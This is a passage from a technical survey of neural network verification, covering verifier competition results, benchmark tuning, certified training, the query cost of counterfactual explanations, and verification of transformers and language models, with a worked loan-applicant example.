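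SuperSimple, which only runs an attack and computes two bounds, solved 46% of all queries without a GPU. It found 85% as many witnesses as α,β-CROWN but gave only 27% as many correct unsat answers. Simple methods can therefore often find a witness, while the more advanced techniques mainly help to prove unsat. In the competition's extended track, four tools found witnesses for all six queries about a network with 1.2 million inputs. A user who wants an explanation can thus often find a counterfactual on a large network but may be unable to prove that it is the nearest.

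### Benchmark selection and tuning

The share of queries that a tool solves in the competition differs from the share it would solve in practice, because the people who propose benchmarks often choose queries for their difficulty. For CIFAR-100, α,β-CROWN's developers removed all queries that plain CROWN could prove, so SuperSimple proved none of the rest. But it solved 149 of 150 queries about malware classifiers, one fewer than the winner.

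α,β-CROWN's developers proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks in the regular track, one of them together with other researchers. This could favour their tool, although Vibecheck matched or beat its score on three of the seven.

Developers also adapt their tools to the benchmarks. NNV's team, for example, chooses its method according to the size of each benchmark's networks and inputs. Kaulen and colleagues report that in 2025 the teams had to fix their settings before the final test queries became public, but the networks and kinds of query could still be familiar. The organisers of the 2026 competition list reducing this tuning as a goal for future years.

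König (*Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, 2025) tested eight verifiers on 79 image classifiers, using 100 images for each. The verifiers ran with their default settings, as an ordinary user might run them, and the images could change by up to 0.012 per pixel. On ReLU networks without max pooling that classify handwritten digits, at least one of the three GPU tools solved 2,308 of 2,500 queries, but all three solved only 948 of them. On digit networks with the smooth activation function tanh, VeriNet solved 556 of 600 queries on a CPU, while the two GPU tools that support tanh solved 319 between them.

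These were older versions of the tools, so the numbers are out of date, but they show that a user can gain a lot by trying a second verifier. König also points out that a GPU tool uses the whole GPU for one query, while a CPU tool can run a separate query on each core. If a bank has to explain many decisions made by a small network, the CPU tool may be cheaper.

### Training a network to be verifiable

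A developer can also make verification easier by changing the network. Certified training computes bounds on the network's outputs and adjusts the weights to tighten those bounds, so that the correct class has the highest score even in the worst case they allow.

For example, interval propagation gives an upper bound of 0.22 for the loan applicant at radius 0.28, which is too high to prove the rejection robust. If training reduced the second neuron's output weight from 1 to 0.1, the bound would fall to 0.46 + 0.026 − 0.5 = −0.014, and interval propagation would prove the query unsat without any splitting. But the network would now reject an applicant at (0.75, 0.6), whom it used to accept. If that applicant would have repaid the loan, the change that made the network easier to verify also introduced an error.

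Ladner and colleagues report results for six image classifiers trained with MTL-IBP, a method that combines interval bounds with training on adversarial examples. Kaulen, who proposed the benchmark, ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 robustness queries per network with a limit of 1,000 seconds each:

| Dataset and radius | Network | Accuracy | Proved robust | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
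| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard width | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 timed out. On CIFAR-10, the networks trained for a radius of 8/255 had far fewer timeouts than those trained for 2/255, although each pixel could change four times as much, but their accuracy was more than 26 percentage points lower. The study includes no networks trained only for accuracy. Good classifiers of that kind label more than 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

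Timeouts can distort a comparison, as the two networks for 2/255 show. The wide network is more accurate than the standard one but has lower proven robustness. If it were robust on every query that timed out, its robustness would be 74.61%, compared with 72.62% for the standard network. The wide network may therefore be more robust, but the verifier could not establish this within the time limit.

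The competition included 60 of these queries, deliberately including 18 that had timed out in the original run. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60 (63%), compared with 95% of the full set.

Certified training helps less with counterfactuals. If the verifier has proved an image robust at 2/255, its nearest counterfactual must be farther away than that. The search then has to use larger boxes than the developer used in training, and the bounds may not be tight for those boxes.

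### How many queries an explanation takes

The cost of an explanation is roughly the number of queries multiplied by the time per query. The following table compares a loan model with 12 features and a digit image with 784 pixels. It assumes that each counterfactual search uses ten bisection steps, and that the robust search needs three candidates:

| Task | Queries, 12 features | Queries, 784 pixels |
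|---|---|---|
| Certify a given counterfactual | 1 | 1 |
| Find the nearest counterfactual | 10 | 10 |
| Find the nearest robust counterfactual | 33 | 33 |
| Find a subset-minimal explanation by deletion | 12 | 784 |
| Find the smallest explanation, worst case | up to 4,096 | up to about 10²³⁶ |

The worst case in the last row requires testing every subset of the features. Bassan and colleagues note that finding the smallest explanation is hard even for networks with a single hidden layer, which is why they turned to additive models.

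With a limit of 60 seconds per query, the 784 queries for the digit could take up to 13 hours. VGG-16 has 150,528 input values, and testing them one at a time would take more than two weeks even if each query took only nine seconds, the time α,β-CROWN needed for the easiest queries in the competition. Testing features in batches, as FaVeX does, can reduce the total time considerably, but only while the verifier can prove large batches irrelevant.

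α,β-CROWN also takes 5.6 seconds to start, so launching it separately for each of the 784 pixels would add 73 minutes. An explanation tool should load the verifier once and keep it running.

More queries also mean more chances of a timeout. If each query had an independent 5% chance of timing out, the verifier would complete all 12 queries for the loan model only 54% of the time, and about 39 of the 784 pixels would remain undecided. But the queries for one input resemble each other, so timeouts probably cluster on the difficult inputs.

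Because the queries are so similar, a verifier can save time by reusing results from earlier ones. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) store the combinations of neuron states that a verifier has ruled out. They prove that a combination ruled out for one query is also impossible for any query about the same network with a smaller input set and the same or a stricter output condition.

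When bisecting for the loan applicant, for example, the query at radius 0.3125 is sat. Before finding the witness, the verifier may have proved that no applicant in the box can be accepted with both neurons on. This is still true in the smaller box at radius 0.28125, so the verifier can skip that case. Facts learned from an unsat query don't carry over, because the next radius is larger. The rule also applies to sufficient explanations, when a tool fails to free a batch of features and tries half of it, since fewer features can then vary.

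Elsaleh and colleagues added the method to Marabou, using a SAT solver to check each new case against the stored combinations. The method made robustness searches, input splitting and sufficient explanations up to 1.9 times as fast. This gain is useful but small, given that an image explanation can require hundreds of queries.

### Transformers and language models

Transformers are harder to verify than ReLU networks of the same size. Their attention layers multiply pairs of values that both depend on the input, then apply softmax, a smooth function that turns scores into weights that add up to 1. Fixing the state of every ReLU neuron therefore doesn't make a transformer linear, as it would a ReLU network. A verifier can reduce the relaxation error by splitting the ranges of the other values into smaller intervals, but it can't eliminate the error.

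The competition's vision transformers have only two or three layers and three attention heads. Their developers replaced layer normalisation, which is nonlinear, with batch normalisation, which is a fixed linear function after training. The networks classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 queries and Vibecheck proved 111, with changes of up to 1/255 per pixel and a limit of 100 seconds. ACT is reported to have proved all 200, but this has not been confirmed.

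For text, one approach is to verify only a small part of the system. In the sentence-classification benchmark, a language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a network with 128 hidden neurons classifies them. The verifier checks only this classifier, and α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 1,080 queries.

In 662 of these queries, the network misclassified a point in the box around a sentence's rewordings. But such a point may not correspond to any real sentence, and a new rewording may fall outside the box. The guarantee therefore covers a region of numbers, and its relevance to actual sentences depends on the language model that converts sentences into those numbers.

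Researchers have also begun to analyse whole language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a zonotope-based method to BERT-tiny, a classifier with 4.4 million parameters, and to GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. For GPT-2, the aim is to show that the most likely next token stays the same when the numbers that represent the input change slightly.

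Part of this method's error bound is an empirical estimate, which the researchers double because this eliminated unsound results near the decision boundary. If the true error were more than twice the estimate, the method could certify something false, so its certificates are weaker than a sound verifier's proofs. For larger input changes, the doubled estimate also uses up much of the top token's lead over the others, so the method can certify less.

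In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and colleagues verify language models with CORA. They write that tools usually give up completeness, but not soundness, to handle large networks. They also cite *ZonoGPT*, a 2026 work by NeuralSAT's developers on verifying large GPT models.

GPT-2 dates from 2019, and today's leading language models are far larger. Explaining their decisions would also require verifying larger input sets than these robustness checks cover. For example, to prove that certain words in a prompt are sufficient for a decision, a verifier would have to let the other words change into any word in the vocabulary. The robustness checks allow only small changes to a word's numerical representation, which usually don't reach another word.

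### Probabilistic verification

Some tools handle larger networks by replacing the proof with a statistical guarantee. NNV and its successor n2v offer a method based on conformal prediction that only runs the network on sample inputs, so the amount of computation doesn't depend on the number of unstable neurons.

The simplest version is to draw m random inputs from the box and record the lowest margin, meaning the correct class's score minus that of its strongest competitor. The probability that another random input has a lower margin is at most 1/(m + 1), which is one in a thousand for 999 samples. If the lowest recorded margin is positive, the network will therefore classify a new random input correctly with a probability of at least 99.9%.

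This guarantee allows rare exceptions, and a counterfactual can be one of them. At radius 0.31, the loan applicant can get the loan only in a small triangle near the corner (0.61, 0.91), which makes up about 0.05% of the box. A thousand random samples would miss the triangle 59% of the time, and the bank might then conclude that no counterfactual exists. More than 99.9% of the inputs in the box do lead to a rejection, but the applicant wants to know whether any input would get her the loan, because she would aim for it rather than move to a random point.

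Sampling is more reliable when there are few inputs. SobolBox, which combines sampling with optimisation, got credit for 204 unsat answers in the competition, all but one of them on networks with at most five inputs. With thousands of inputs, a region that an attacker could find may be so small that random samples almost never land in it.

A probabilistic guarantee is better suited to random deviations from a recommended target, because nobody chooses them to exploit a weak point. As with APΔS, its reliability depends on how accurate the assumed distribution is.
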